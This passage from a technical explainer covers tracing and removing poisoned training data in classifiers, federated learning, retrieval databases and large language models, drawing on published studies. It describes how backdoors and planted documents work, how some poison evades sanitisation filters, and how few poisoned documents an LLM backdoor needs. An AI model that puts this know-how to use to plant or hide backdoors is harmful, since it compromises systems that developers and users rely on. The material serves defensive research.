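The precision looks poor, ranging from 2.1% to 37.3% in six tests on small images. Recall was above 96% for the backdoors but only 19.4% on CIFAR-10 for Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack aimed at one chosen image. Even so, retraining without the flagged images brought attack success below 5% in all six tests, and no rival method did this in more than three. Recall can evidently be misleading when only a few of the poisoned examples cause the attack to succeed.

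The malware company should collect several misclassified files before it starts tracing. When Li and colleagues tested the patch attack on a larger set of photographs, precision rose from 49.0% with one known attack input to 66.7% with five, though ten gave almost no further improvement. The company should also trace from those misclassified files rather than from a poisoned training file it happens to have found. When Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image in the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, recall fell to 8.4% and the attack still worked after retraining.

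Shan and colleagues report that Poison Forensics achieved 99.7% precision and 96.8% recall against Witches' Brew on the same dataset, compared with 3.3% and 19.4% for Δ-Influence. Li and colleagues did not compare Δ-Influence with Poison Forensics, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the method rather than the setup.

### Tracing participants in federated learning

In federated learning, the server never sees the training data, so it can only trace the participants who sent the harmful updates. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, do this with a system called FLForensics. The server saves the shared model and everyone's updates at intervals during training. After an attack, it scores each participant $i$ by how far their updates pushed the model towards the wrong label $y$ on the attack input $x$:

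$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^\top g_t^{(i)}$$

The sum runs over the saved rounds in which the participant took part. $w_t$ is the shared model, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the participant's update, and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate.

On its own, this score also flags honest participants. A participant whose data is mostly cat pictures pushes the model towards "cat" on every input, including an attack input that the attacker wants labelled "cat". The server therefore calculates a second score on an unrelated input, which can be random noise. The honest participant with the cat pictures scores high on both inputs, while a malicious participant scores high only on the attack input.

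In tests on five datasets, with a fifth of the participants malicious, FLForensics classified 95% to 100% of all participants correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest participants and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones. It needed about 15 gigabytes of storage for 100 participants training on CIFAR-10, which is little for a server, but a large model would need far more.

The problem with the cat owner also affects ordinary training on central data. Jia and colleagues tested several methods on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 in which the attacker's target class was one of the larger ones. Poison Forensics found all the poison but wrongly flagged 18.9% of the clean images. With 10% poison, that implies a precision of about 37%, far below 98.4%. A method based on GAS did about as badly. Adding the unrelated input reduced the false alarms to 0.8%. Malware collections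 are often unbalanced too, so the company should check its class sizes before relying on the headline figures.

### Tracing documents in a retrieval database

Some chatbots look up documents in a database before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can plant false documents in the database without affecting the model's training, and the operator fixes this by deleting them. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGForensics, which uses a user's complaint to find these documents.

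The search starts with the user's question and the wrong answer. The system retrieves the five documents that best match the question and uses a language model to check whether each one is meant to induce the wrong answer. It removes the documents that are, retrieves five more, and stops once it has found five that aren't. The system only has to examine a handful of documents from a database that may hold millions, because planted documents must match the question well enough for the chatbot to retrieve them.

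Across three attacks and three question collections, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of the documents correctly. It flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless documents and missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. Its accuracy stayed above 96% against adaptive attacks, which were designed with knowledge of the defence. In one, the attacker added a sentence to each planted document claiming that the document would lead to the correct answer. In another, the attacker inserted the correct answer into the false text.

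The judging model is instructed to ignore whether a document is true. This keeps its own knowledge out of the decision, but the model then couldn't distinguish a document with an honest mistake from a planted one. An operator would probably want to delete both, though only the planted document is evidence of an attack.

### Records of where the data came from

Records of each file's origin and arrival date can make these searches easier, mainly by leaving fewer clean files among the suspects. Suppose the replay on older versions narrows the search to the months between January and April, when 6,000 files arrived, including all 500 poisoned ones. The hypothetical screen from earlier, which catches 90% of the poisoned files and flags 5% of the clean ones, would now flag 450 poisoned and 275 clean files. The same screen's precision would rise from 15% to 62%.

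Records also help after a search. Suppose a traceback method flags 2,500 files across the whole collection. Three accounts supplied 600 files, and 490 of those (82%) are flagged, compared with about 4% of the files from all other accounts. The company can treat most of the flags on other accounts' files as false alarms and examine all 600 files from the three accounts, including the 110 that the method did not flag. This improves both precision and recall, which adjusting a threshold cannot normally do. The pattern also shows where the poison entered, so the company can drop a supplier or secure a server.

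If the attacker spread the files over hundreds of accounts, the company would have to look for other links, such as a shared compile time. An attacker who can edit the records could shift the blame to someone else. Shan and colleagues consider keeping trustworthy records of where data came from an unsolved problem.

### Poison designed to pass inspection

Screening depends on poisoned examples looking unusual, but attackers can make them look normal. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang searched for the most harmful poison that would still pass the filters. They also placed poisoned points close together so that filters for isolated points would not flag them. With 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, while older attacks that ignored the filters failed.

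Clean-label backdoors in malware data can evade detection without that effort. Severi and colleagues found both activation clustering and spectral signatures ineffective against their backdoors, and the 2.1% precision in the table above confirms this for spectral signatures. Harmless programs vary so much that a small pattern shared by the poisoned examples may not be the main source of variation in the class.

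Adaptive attackers have had less success against traceback so far. Shan and colleagues let an attacker who knew their whole system disguise the poison as ordinary data, split it into separate groups, or add decoy files. In the results they give in detail, precision stayed at 94% or above wherever the attack still worked, and attack success usually dropped before precision did. When the attacker moved the poison for a face-recognition backdoor closer to ordinary data, attack success fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while precision fell only to 95.9%. Jia and colleagues saw the same pattern in federated learning. However, the inventors of each defence ran these tests themselves, and independent attackers often do better.

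Screening has a more basic limit. As mentioned earlier, Khaddaj and colleagues showed that without assumptions, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. A screen that uses only the data must produce the same result whether an attacker planted the 500 odd programs or a small software firm wrote them.

Khaddaj and colleagues respond by assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. The other methods rely on assumptions of their own:

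| Method | What the defender has to assume |
|---|---|
| RONI | A single poisoned example lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs |
| Activation clustering | Poison forms a separate, smaller group within its class |
| Spectral signatures | Poison causes most of the variation within its class |
| Poison Forensics | Poison from one attack affects the weights in similar ways and makes up at most half of the data |
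| GAS | The attacker can add only a few examples, so each must have unusual influence |
| Δ-Influence | The influence of poison, but not of clean data, collapses when the attack input changes |
| FLForensics | Malicious participants push towards the target label on attack inputs but not on unrelated ones |
| RAGForensics | Planted documents match the question and support the wrong answer |

Traceback has one advantage here, because the defender also knows about a specific mistake. If the odd programs came from a software firm, the defender may never see malware with the same properties, so it would have no mistake to trace. If it does see such malware, it will want to deal with those 500 files whoever made them, although traceback cannot show whether anyone acted deliberately.

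Traceback finds only the poison behind the mistake under investigation. Poison Forensics kept precision and recall above 98.4% when one input combined two triggers that led to the same wrong label, but Shan and colleagues leave unrelated attacks on the same model out of scope. FLForensics and RAGForensics also fail against untargeted poisoning, where no particular wrong answer links the mistake to its cause. If two attackers have poisoned the malware company's data, the company must run a separate search for each. It cannot trace a backdoor that nobody has used yet, because it has no mistake to start from.

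## Retraining on cleansed data

Once the malware company has a list of suspect files, it can remove them and train a new classifier on the rest. The procedure has five steps.

1. Cleanse the data. The company deletes or corrects the suspect files, both in the training set and in the files it keeps back for testing, which usually come from the same sources.
2. Close the route. It drops the supplier or account that delivered the poison, or secures the server, and checks new files before they join the training set.
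3. Choose the starting weights. Fresh random weights carry nothing over. Saved weights have to meet the same date condition as a version chosen for rollback.
4. Train with the original program and settings, so that any change in behaviour comes from the change in data.
5. Rebuild every model that took weights, labels or outputs from the old classifier.

The second step is difficult for security companies because they must keep collecting files from strangers. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for systems that detect network intrusions and malware. Operators retrain these systems on unfamiliar inputs to keep up with change, but an attacker's marked files also look unfamiliar. The researchers propose adding increasing amounts of random noise to each incoming file and watching the classifier's malware score.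 Noise tends to break a trigger, so the score should change most for marked malicious files, less for files that reflect real change, and least for familiar files. The filter is meant to work even when the classifier already has the backdoor. Their results on network traffic and Android malware are preliminary.

### Deleting, relabelling or restoring

The simplest way to cleanse data is to delete the poisoned examples, but relabelling them can be better when the attacker changed the labels. If a photograph of a dog has a patch on it and the label "cat", retraining with the correct label helps the model learn to ignore the patch. Relabelling does not help with the malware company's 500 files, because their labels were already correct.

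The company could also try to undo the attacker's changes to the files. *PD-AutoR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that detects poisoned examples and restores them before training. The network trains partly on the poisoned examples it has to restore and learns which areas of each one need repair. The paper reports high accuracy in both detection and restoration but calls its experiments preliminary.

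Restoration makes the most sense where data is scarce or the attacker has altered a lot of it. The malware company would lose only 2% of its harmless files by deleting all the poisoned ones, so it has little to gain from restoring them. Restoration would also add a risk, because a badly restored file may still contain enough of the trigger for the model to learn the attacker's rule.

### What retraining guarantees

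Under the strict definition in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019), an example has been removed from a model only if the resulting model follows the same distribution as models trained without that example from the start. The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. Retraining from scratch without the example meets this definition automatically.

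If $S$ is the training set, $F$ the set of removed examples and $A$ the training algorithm, the new model is

$$M_{\text{new}} = A(S \setminus F)$$

The examples in $F$ have no influence on this model, but the algorithm still learns from any poison outside $F$. If there are $P$ poisoned examples and $F$ has recall $R$ and precision $p$, the company leaves $(1-R)P$ poisoned examples in the training data and discards $RP(1/p - 1)$ good ones.

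The table applies this to the 500 poisoned files. The first row uses the lowest average precision and recall that Shan and colleagues reported for Poison Forensics. The last row again assumes that all the poisoned files were among the 6,000 that arrived between January and April.

| What the company removes | Poisoned files left | Good files lost |
|---|---|---|
| Files found with 96.8% recall and 98.4% precision | 16 | 8 |
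| Files found with 80% recall and 98.4% precision | 100 | 7 |
| Everything that arrived between January and April | 0 | 5,500 |

Losing eight clean files out of 50,000 will make no measurable difference, but missing poisoned files may leave the backdoor in place. The company should therefore set its search to favour recall, even if precision falls considerably. At the extreme, it could remove everything from the suspect months. That would discard 11% of the data, including the newest malware from that period, but the company wouldn't have to identify any poisoned files.

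### When part of the poison remains

Researchers who study data deletion for privacy treat retraining from scratch as the gold standard, because the people requesting deletion specify which data to remove. After poisoning, nobody supplies a complete list. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) measures the effect of having an incomplete list.

Their main backdoor experiment happens to match the company's numbers. They used the BadNets attack to poison 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a few white pixels as the trigger. They then removed a random 10% of the poisoned images, retrained from scratch, and measured how often the new model correctly classified test images with the trigger. They repeated this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%.

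Retraining worked very well when all 500 poisoned images were removed. Removing less than 80% of them brought no improvement, and even 80% was not enough. The results were the same on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on PCam, a collection of medical scans in which the model has to recognise cancer in lymph nodes. Poisoning 0.2% or 2% of the CIFAR images instead of 1% gave similar results.

The smallest of these attacks created a backdoor by poisoning 0.2% of CIFAR-10, which is 100 images. A developer who removes 80% of 500 poisoned images still retrains on 100, as many as in that attack, which helps to explain the failure.

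Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, repeated the experiment and scored each repair against a model trained without any poison. Retraining scored 99.99% when they had removed all the poison, but only 40.68% on average over all levels of recall from 10% to 100%. That average includes the complete removals, so the incomplete ones must have averaged about 34%. The poisoned model scored 18.24% without any repair.

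Further experiments used larger photographs, a different type of neural network and two harder triggers: a faint wave pattern across the whole image and a patch that moves between corners. Retraining, which here meant fine-tuning a pretrained model again, beat doing nothing by 9 to 29 percentage points on average. This gain is modest, given that the averages include the cases of complete removal.

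Goel and colleagues found a different pattern with an attack that changed only labels. They swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, which is 10% of the data, and did the same with maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. Retraining results improved steadily as they removed more of the wrong labels. This is probably because each swapped label does a little damage of its own, whereas the backdoor images all contain the same simple rule, which the model can learn from only some of them.

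One method, selective synaptic dampening, removed the white-pixel backdoor even when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. It shrinks the weights that matter most to the known poison instead of retraining the model. But it lowered accuracy on other images by an average of 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100, and it did not undo the effect of the swapped labels.

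For the malware company, 16 leftover poisoned files would probably do no harm. Its poison is harder to learn from than the poison Goel and colleagues used, because the labels are correct. Severi and colleagues needed to poison 1% to 2% of the training files for a strong effect, and 16 files are 0.03%. Goel and colleagues also removed poison at random, whereas the poison that Poison Forensics missed was mostly ineffective. I would be less confident about 100 leftover files.

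A hundred files are 0.2% of the collection, and nobody has established how many poisoned files can safely remain in this kind of attack. Some screens also miss the best-disguised poison, which makes the files left behind more dangerous than a random sample of the poisoned ones. Goel and colleagues assumed that every removed image was poisoned, and they did not test attackers who plan for the repair.

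In a real incident, the company can't calculate the search's recall, because it doesn't know that there were 500 poisoned files. It can only try the known attack inputs on the retrained model. If they still work, it can trace them again, remove the files it finds and retrain. Two searches with 80% recall would leave 20 files instead of 100 if they missed files independently. But a second search with the same method will tend to miss the same files, so a different method is the better choice.

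### Recall on a large body of text

Language models learn from far more data than any developer can check, so it matters whether a large amount of clean text offsets the effect of a small amount of poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

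Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document had a normal opening, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful attack made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

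The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

This changes what a developer should aim for when cleansing a large collection. The share of the poison removed matters less than the number of documents left. If the attack fails with $c$ documents and the attacker planted $P$, the developer needs a recall of at least

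$$R \ge 1 - \frac{c}{P}$$

With $c = 100$, the figure from these experiments, the requirement rises quickly with the size of the attack.

| Documents planted | Recall needed to leave no more than 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

An attacker who expects a clean-up can simply plant more. The developer, meanwhile, can't compensate for missed documents by adding clean ones.

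Precision will be very low, but that may be tolerable. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come in documents of 1,000 tokens each, which makes 260 million documents. A screen that wrongly flags 1% of them discards 2.6 million good documents to catch at most 250 bad ones. The developer still keeps 99% of the text, but can't have people review everything the screen flags.

The figure of 100 comes from one attack and shouldn't be treated as a general safety limit. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset) so that a trigger made it answer in German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and ranged from 20 examples at the highest setting to 90 at the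 lowest. Retraining at a lower rate may therefore give some protection against poisoned examples that the cleansing missed, though the researchers did not test this as a repair.

Further training on clean data can weaken an existing backdoor. In Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, a backdoor that switched the output to German weakened only slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of ordinary training. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. Fine-tuning was more effective. When Llama 3.1 8B had a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, fine-tuning on up to 100,000 clean examples reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

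Examples that contradicted the backdoor worked fastest. The researchers trained the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and 2,000 brought it almost to zero in Pythia. A defender would need to know what the backdoor does to write such examples.

These results suggest training on the least trusted data first and the most trusted last, so that clean data follows any poison the search missed. This precaution would take little effort, but it can't replace a thorough search.

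### Models derived from the old one

Repairing a classifier is of limited use if the original has passed its backdoor on to other models. The backdoor can spread through the original's weights, outputs or labels.

A chatbot fine-tuned from a poisoned language model inherits its weights and may keep its backdoor. Fine-tuning cleaned the models in the experiments above, but Souly and colleagues warn that they did not test realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In one earlier study, gibberish backdoors survived such training while backdoors for harmful requests mostly did not. In another, by Hubinger and colleagues, backdoors survived more often in larger models. An organisation that built ten chatbots on a poisoned model should therefore repair that model and fine-tune all ten again from the new weights.

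In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, for example to run a malware scanner on a phone. If the larger model was poisoned, the developer should repeat the distillation with the repaired model, because some of the files used the first time may have contained the trigger.

Labels are the easiest route to overlook. If the company labels new files with its classifier's verdicts, the marked malware that version 14 classifies as harmless in September enters version 15's training data with that label. These files are worse than the original poison because the model learns the attacker's rule directly from them. They also come from ordinary customers, months after the attacker's uploads, so a search by account or arrival date would miss them.

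The company therefore needs a record of every label its models assigned. It should discard the labels that versions 13 and 14 have produced since version 13's release in May, and have the files relabelled by other means or by the repaired classifier. Any model the company rebuilds before correcting the labels may learn the backdoor again.

### Preparing for the cost

Retraining took Goel and colleagues about 50 minutes on one graphics card, compared with under two minutes for dampening. A company with 50,000 files can repeat a run of that length many times. For a language model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, the computing time is a serious obstacle, and developers can reduce it only if they prepare before the attack.

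Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to retrain a model after removing examples from its data. They intended it for privacy requests and expressly excluded poisoning. The developer divides the data into separate shards and trains one model on each, and the models vote on every input. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice, so retraining can start from the last save before the removed example was added.

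With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA made retraining 4.63 times faster for 8 deletions from a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 deletions from a set of house-number images. Accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions, and top-five accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the model's top five answers) fell by 19.45 points because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced that loss to about two points.

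Poisoning is a bad fit for this design. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while deletions number less than three times the shards, which would be 60 here. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists simultaneous deletions across several shards as a weakness. If $K$ deletions fall at random on $N$ shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

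$$N\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{K}\right)$$

For 500 poisoned files and 20 shards, that is practically all 20.

The company can avoid this by assigning files to shards by source. If the attacker's 500 files came from three accounts, and each account's files all went to one shard, at most three models would need retraining. Those three could not outvote the other 17, so the backdoor might never have worked. But a shard built from a few sources may not be representative of the world's software. SISA, like any retraining, also does not remove poison that the company misses, which stays in its shard.

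Saved checkpoints are a simpler preparation, but they are of limited use. Most training programs shuffle the data and go through it many times, so the model is trained on some of the poison early in the first pass, and nearly every checkpoint from that run is unsafe. Checkpoints are useful if the company adds data in order of arrival, as with SISA's slices. It could go back to the weights from before 10 March, when the first marked files came in, and train only on the cleansed data from that date onwards. Training in order of arrival conflicts with the precaution of training on the least trusted data first, unless the newest data is also the most trusted, which is rare.

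In federated learning, retraining can mean asking thousands of phones to repeat months of work. Rollback is often impossible as well, since the server may not know in which round the attack began. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, have the server do most of the work instead. During the original training, it stores the shared model and every participant's update in each round. After detecting the malicious participants, it removes them, starts from fresh weights and estimates what the others would have sent:

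$$\hat{g}_t^{(i)} = \bar{g}_t^{(i)} + H_t^{(i)}\,(\hat{w}_t - \bar{w}_t)$$

Here $\bar{g}_t^{(i)}$ is the stored update from participant $i$ in round $t$, $\bar{w}_t$ is the stored model and $\hat{w}_t$ is the model under repair. The matrix $H_t^{(i)}$ describes how the participant's update changes with the weights, and the server approximates it from earlier rounds. Because errors can build up, the server requests real updates in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks suspiciously large.

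In a test on handwritten digits, 40 malicious participants planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced the attack success rate to 1%, with an error rate of 7% on ordinary digits, but FedRecover required on average 88% less computation and communication from participants than full retraining. Cao and colleagues also prove that the two methods produce similar models, but the proof relies on assumptions about the loss function that neural networks don't satisfy.

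FedRecover still matched full retraining when the server had missed some malicious participants or removed some honest ones. How the server combines updates may explain part of this tolerance. In the digits test it used a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each weight before averaging. Such rules can withstand a few attackers but not many, so finding most of the malicious participants may be enough.

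## Repairing a poisoned model without full retraining

A developer can edit the compromised model instead of training a new one, and try to remove only what it learned from the poisoned data. Retraining is practical for the malware company, so it has little reason to edit its model. But retraining a large language model can mean repeating weeks or months of computation.

Besides cost, another reason to avoid full retraining is that the original data may be gone, as Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*. Privacy law can limit how long a company keeps the data, and some may be missing if a chatbot learns from its users. An organisation that bought its model from a supplier never had the data. Goel and colleagues found that retraining also fails if too much poison stays in the data.

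### Repairs that need only clean data

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues to train the compromised model on data believed to be clean. At step $t$ the weights change by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on a batch of clean data and $\eta$ is the step size. The reasoning is that a few hundred poisoned files among 50,000 can't have moved the weights very far, so sound weights should be close by. Some versions add random noise to each step. Others change only the last few layers of the network, either by training them further or by starting them again from fresh weights.

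Training on clean data does little to remove a backdoor. The company's classifier already judges nearly all its clean files correctly, so the gradient is small. Few of those files contain the trigger, so training on them barely changes the weights that respond to it.

Pruning tries to remove a backdoor by deleting neurons. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed it in 2018, assuming that a backdoor relies on neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data begins to fall. The same researchers showed that an attacker who controls training can make the backdoor rely on neurons that clean inputs also activate. They therefore recommended fine-tuning after pruning, a combination they called fine-pruning.

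An attacker who can only contribute training files has less control over which neurons learn the trigger. But the neurons that stay inactive on the malware company's clean sample may be the ones that recognise rare kinds of software, and deleting them would cause errors on those programs.

### Repairs that use the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can add it to clean examples, keep their correct labels, and fine-tune the model to ignore it. A defender who doesn't know it can try to reconstruct it from the model. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes each class $t$ in turn and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any input to that class:

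$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ marks which parts of the input to replace, $p$ is the pattern to put there, and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. A larger $\lambda$ steers the search toward smaller masks. In an unpoisoned image classifier, it takes a large change to get every picture labeled "cat". If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, the defender treats that change as a trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

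Reconstructing the trigger works best for small patches, and the search may miss a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The comparison also needs many classes, but a malware classifier has only two. The malware company can skip the reconstruction, however, because it has already copied the unusual properties from the offending file into other malware to test for a trigger. It can train on those files, labelled malicious, much as Souly and colleagues used counterexamples to weaken backdoors in language models. The repair covers only the triggers the defender has found.

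### Repairs that use the poisoned examples

Gradient ascent is training in reverse. The developer changes the weights so that the loss on the known poison $U$ goes up:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_U(\theta_t)$$

The usual loss has no upper limit, so the process of raising it on the poisoned data doesn't stop by itself once the model has forgotten the poison. The process also changes weights that the model uses for ordinary inputs. NegGrad+ therefore lowers the loss on the remaining data at the same time. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the remaining data and to differ from them on the poison.

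These methods are poorly suited to clean-label poison, because a sound classifier should still classify the attacker's 500 files as harmless. Training the model to misclassify them may weaken the backdoor, but it also teaches the model something false, and the developer has no obvious point to stop.

Selective synaptic dampening, which Goel and colleagues tested, shrinks the weights that matter much more to the poison than to the training data as a whole:

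$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}\beta_i\,\theta_i & \text{if } F_{U,i} > \alpha F_{S,i}\\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \beta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_{S,i}}{F_{U,i}},\, 1\right)$$

$F_{U,i}$ measures how important weight $i$ is for the known poison, and $F_{S,i}$ measures how important it is for the whole training set. Both are estimated from squared gradients (the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix). The developer chooses the threshold $\alpha$ and the strength $\lambda$. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that is 50 times as important for the poison as for the whole training set shrinks to a fiftieth of its value, while a weight that is 5 times as important doesn't change.

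The training set $S$ still includes any poison that the search missed. Schoepf and colleagues explain that this poison is too small a part of $S$ to affect the average much, so dampening can work from an incomplete list.

### Eight methods with a complete list of the poison

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, giving them an easier task than a real defender would face. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computation spent on the original training. The methods were continued training without noise, continued training with noise, continued training of only the last three layers, retraining of those layers from fresh weights, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and dampening.

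The researchers trained the image model, a standard network called ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data). For the text model, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights on 25,000 film reviews to classify each as positive or negative.

The researchers used four kinds of poison. The first, indiscriminate poison, is a form of availability poisoning. The second was targeted poison, for which they used Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack on one chosen image. The third was a backdoor, which they planted in GPT-2 by changing the labels of the 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney". The fourth, Gaussian poison, is faint random noise that does no noticeable harm but lets researchers check whether a model retains traces of the data.

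No method removed all four. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 after indiscriminate poisoning with 1,250 images (2.5% of the training set). Each partial repair ran for ten epochs.

| Repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.62% |
| Continued training on the remaining data | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 84.15% |
| Continued training, last layers only | 63.80% |
| Last layers retrained from fresh weights | 43.26% |
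| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.24% |

Continued training recovered 17 of the nearly 20 points lost to the attack. Changing only the last layers left the model worse than before, and gradient ascent reduced it to chance level. Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB completely fails against indiscriminate poison, which seems inconsistent with their own figure of 84.15%. They also list retraining at 87.04% after two epochs. If this means two epochs from fresh weights, which would be remarkably quick, retraining beat every repair in the table with a fifth of the computation.

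This attack was extreme because the researchers let the attacker alter the images without limit, which they concede may be unrealistic. The same continued training usually failed against targeted poison, which is more realistic. The repaired models kept competitive accuracy on ordinary images, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have approved them. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted poison in ResNet-18 but lowered accuracy by well over 10 points. The sample for these findings was small because the researchers could test repairs only on the target images where Witches' Brew had fooled the model, about 29 of every 100.

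The results for GPT-2 were no better, as none of the six methods the researchers tried removed the "Disney" backdoor. Retraining the last layers had worked fairly well against Gaussian poison when GPT-2 only had to choose between two labels, but it failed when the model had to generate its answer as text. The researchers suspect that replacing those layers ruined the model's ability to generate text. They conclude that unlearning methods are not yet "ready for prime time" as a substitute for retraining.

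### Why the repairs fell short

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poison moves the weights much further than the same amount of clean data does, so a repair with a tenth of the original budget runs out of steps before it can move them back. To test this, they used logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, on image features taken from ResNet-18. They trained it with and without 384 poisoned images and measured the distance between the two sets of weights:

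$$\lVert \theta(S) - \theta(S \setminus U) \rVert_1$$

The distance was much larger than when they left out 384 random clean images.

The other explanation concerns direction. Let $v$ be the difference between the compromised weights and the sound ones, and $g_t$ the gradient on a batch of clean data. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos(v, g_t) = \frac{\langle v,\, g_t\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert\, \lVert g_t\rVert}$$

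If the cosine is close to zero, training on clean data moves the weights at right angles to the direction that would undo the poisoning, and a larger budget would not help much. The researchers found a cosine close to zero in linear regression on 10,000 artificial data points, to which they had added 1,000 poisoned ones. For comparison, they removed 3,200 clean points, a number chosen to shift the weights as far as the poisoning had.

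Unlike neural networks, both of these simple models have a single best set of weights, so the experiments make the explanations plausible but don't show that they hold for ResNet-18 or GPT-2. The second explanation also doesn't fit the main results well, because the linear experiment used indiscriminate poison, and continued training on clean data mostly repaired that kind of poison in ResNet-18. The second explanation seems to fit targeted poison and backdoors better, since the clean data there contains almost no information about how the model should treat the attacker's inputs.

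If the second explanation is right, a repair has to use the poisoned examples themselves. A privacy experiment by Warnecke and colleagues suggests the same. They inserted many copies of a sentence with an invented telephone number into *Alice in Wonderland* and trained a small text model on the result. The model memorised the number. They then replaced the number in the text and fine-tuned the model on the corrected version for one epoch, but an attacker could still have extracted the original number. A direct update of the weights, calculated from both the original and the corrected sentences, made extraction impossible.

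### Why a standard test missed the failure

Researchers often check unlearning with a membership test, which guesses whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The standard version calculates the model's loss on the example $z$ and guesses "yes" if

$$\ell(\theta, z) \le \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. After perfect unlearning, the test should flag forgotten examples exactly as often as examples the model has never met.

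Most of the eight methods did well on this test, but the compromised model would have too. When Pawelczyk and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of unseen examples, the test found only about 1% of the poisoned examples even before any repair. A model can have a low loss on an image because it trained on that image or because the image is easy, and the test can't reliably distinguish these cases.

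Gaussian poison permits a more sensitive test, because the researchers keep a record of the noise $\xi_z$ that they added to each image. They take the clean original, calculate the gradient $g_z$ of the loss with respect to its pixels, and measure how well the two line up:

$$I_z = \frac{\langle g_z,\, \xi_z\rangle}{\epsilon_p\, \lVert g_z\rVert_2}$$

Here $\epsilon_p$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The average of $I_z$ is zero if the model has no trace of the noise, and shifts if the model trained on the noisy image. At the same 1% false alarm rate, this test found 2.8% of the poisoned images both before repair and after continued training. Continued training with noise had the lowest rate on these images, 1.5%, but lost about two and a half points of accuracy compared with retraining.

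These traces matter less for recovery than for privacy. A remnant of random noise that changes no prediction doesn't harm the malware company's customers. But the finding means a developer can't certify a repair by looking at the model's loss on the poisoned examples. Running the attack again on fresh inputs is a better check because it measures the behaviour the attacker wanted.

### Better results with conspicuous triggers

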